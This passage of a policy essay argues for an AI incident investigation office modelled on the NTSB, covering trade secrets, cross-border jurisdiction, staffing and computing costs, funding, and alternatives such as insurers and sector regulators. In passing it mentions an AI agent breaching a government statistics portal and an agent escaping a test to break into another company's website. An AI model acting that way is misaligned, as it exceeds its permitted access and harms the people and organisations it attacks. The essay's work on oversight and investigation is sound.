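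A developer could reasonably fear that investigators would leak trade secrets such as its weights or training methods. The NTSB already handles trade secrets. It can share them with other agencies or with a court that keeps them confidential, and can publish them only when necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the owner a chance to object. The board decides whether to publish, whereas under Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements the company decides what counts as confidential, though evaluators can dispute it. An AI board could also examine weights on the developer's premises, using the board's own software and staff, so that no copy leaves the building.

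When an airliner crashes abroad, an international agreement determines who investigates. The country where the crash happened normally leads, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative. No such agreement exists for AI. After an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare statistics portal, Australian officials could examine their own servers, but OpenAI, an American company, held the transcripts. A treaty could give the country where the harm occurred the right to send a representative and receive a copy of the relevant records. It could also require the developer's country to use its powers on request. Until such a treaty exists, investigators will often need either the developer's consent or a slow request between governments.

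**Staffing and cost.** The NTSB has roughly 430 employees and a budget of about $140 million a year, or around $325,000 per employee. Under the earlier workload estimate, an AI investigator would need 46 investigators if incidents scoring 8 points or more received full investigations, and 141 if the threshold were 6. Adding one support worker for every two investigators brings the total to 69 or about 212 staff, who would cost about $22 million or $69 million a year at the NTSB's budget per employee.

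Computing could roughly double the cost. If every full investigation used $400,000 of computing, as the Hugging Face investigation did, the computing for 40 investigations would cost $16 million, and for 198 it would cost $79 million. The smaller office would then cost about $38 million in total and the larger one about $148 million, which is more than the NTSB's whole budget. Most incidents would produce far less text than the Hugging Face attack, so computing would probably cost less than this. Staff would probably cost more than estimated, because AI companies pay experienced researchers several times what the federal government normally can.

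Congress could fund the office from general taxes or from a levy on large developers. A levy should depend on a developer's size and go through the Treasury, so that no company could cut the office's income after an unwelcome finding. The office would need to keep investigators off cases involving their recent employers. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

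### Objections to a new agency

Aviation is one industry with a fairly small number of manufacturers, while companies in almost every industry use AI. An agency that investigated both misdiagnoses and bad trades would need doctors and financial specialists as well as AI experts. It would also overlap with existing investigators such as the NTSB, which did not need a separate AI board to examine Uber's software after the Tempe crash.

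Investigations may also be too slow. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to investigate a major accident, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Like the NTSB, an AI board could publish preliminary facts within about a month and issue urgent recommendations before it finishes. But its final explanation of a retired model's behaviour would be of limited help to people using later models, unless the developer was still doing whatever caused that behaviour.

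Insurers could do some of the investigating without a new agency. An insurer can refuse to pay unless its client has kept logs and lets an examiner see them. It also sees claims from many companies, so it may notice a common fault early. However, insurers have a financial interest in findings that let them reject a claim, and they seldom publish what they learn. Some are also trying to avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, widely used American policy forms have let insurers exclude injuries involving generative AI from a business's general liability cover, and a business with no other cover for those injuries would have no insurer to investigate them.

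Sector regulators are the more promising alternative, because they already have legal powers and know their industries. A financial regulator could demand the advisory firm's records immediately, but it might have no authority over the model's provider and would probably have nobody who could run the replays. Other incidents, such as an agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company's website, have no obvious regulator.

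A small technical office could fill both gaps at a lower cost than a full agency. It would lend examiners to sector regulators and lead only the cases that none of them covers. Congress should create it with its own budget and the power to demand evidence from any developer or deployer. The office should also be able to order a company to preserve a model and its logs on the day an incident comes to light, before anyone has decided who will investigate.
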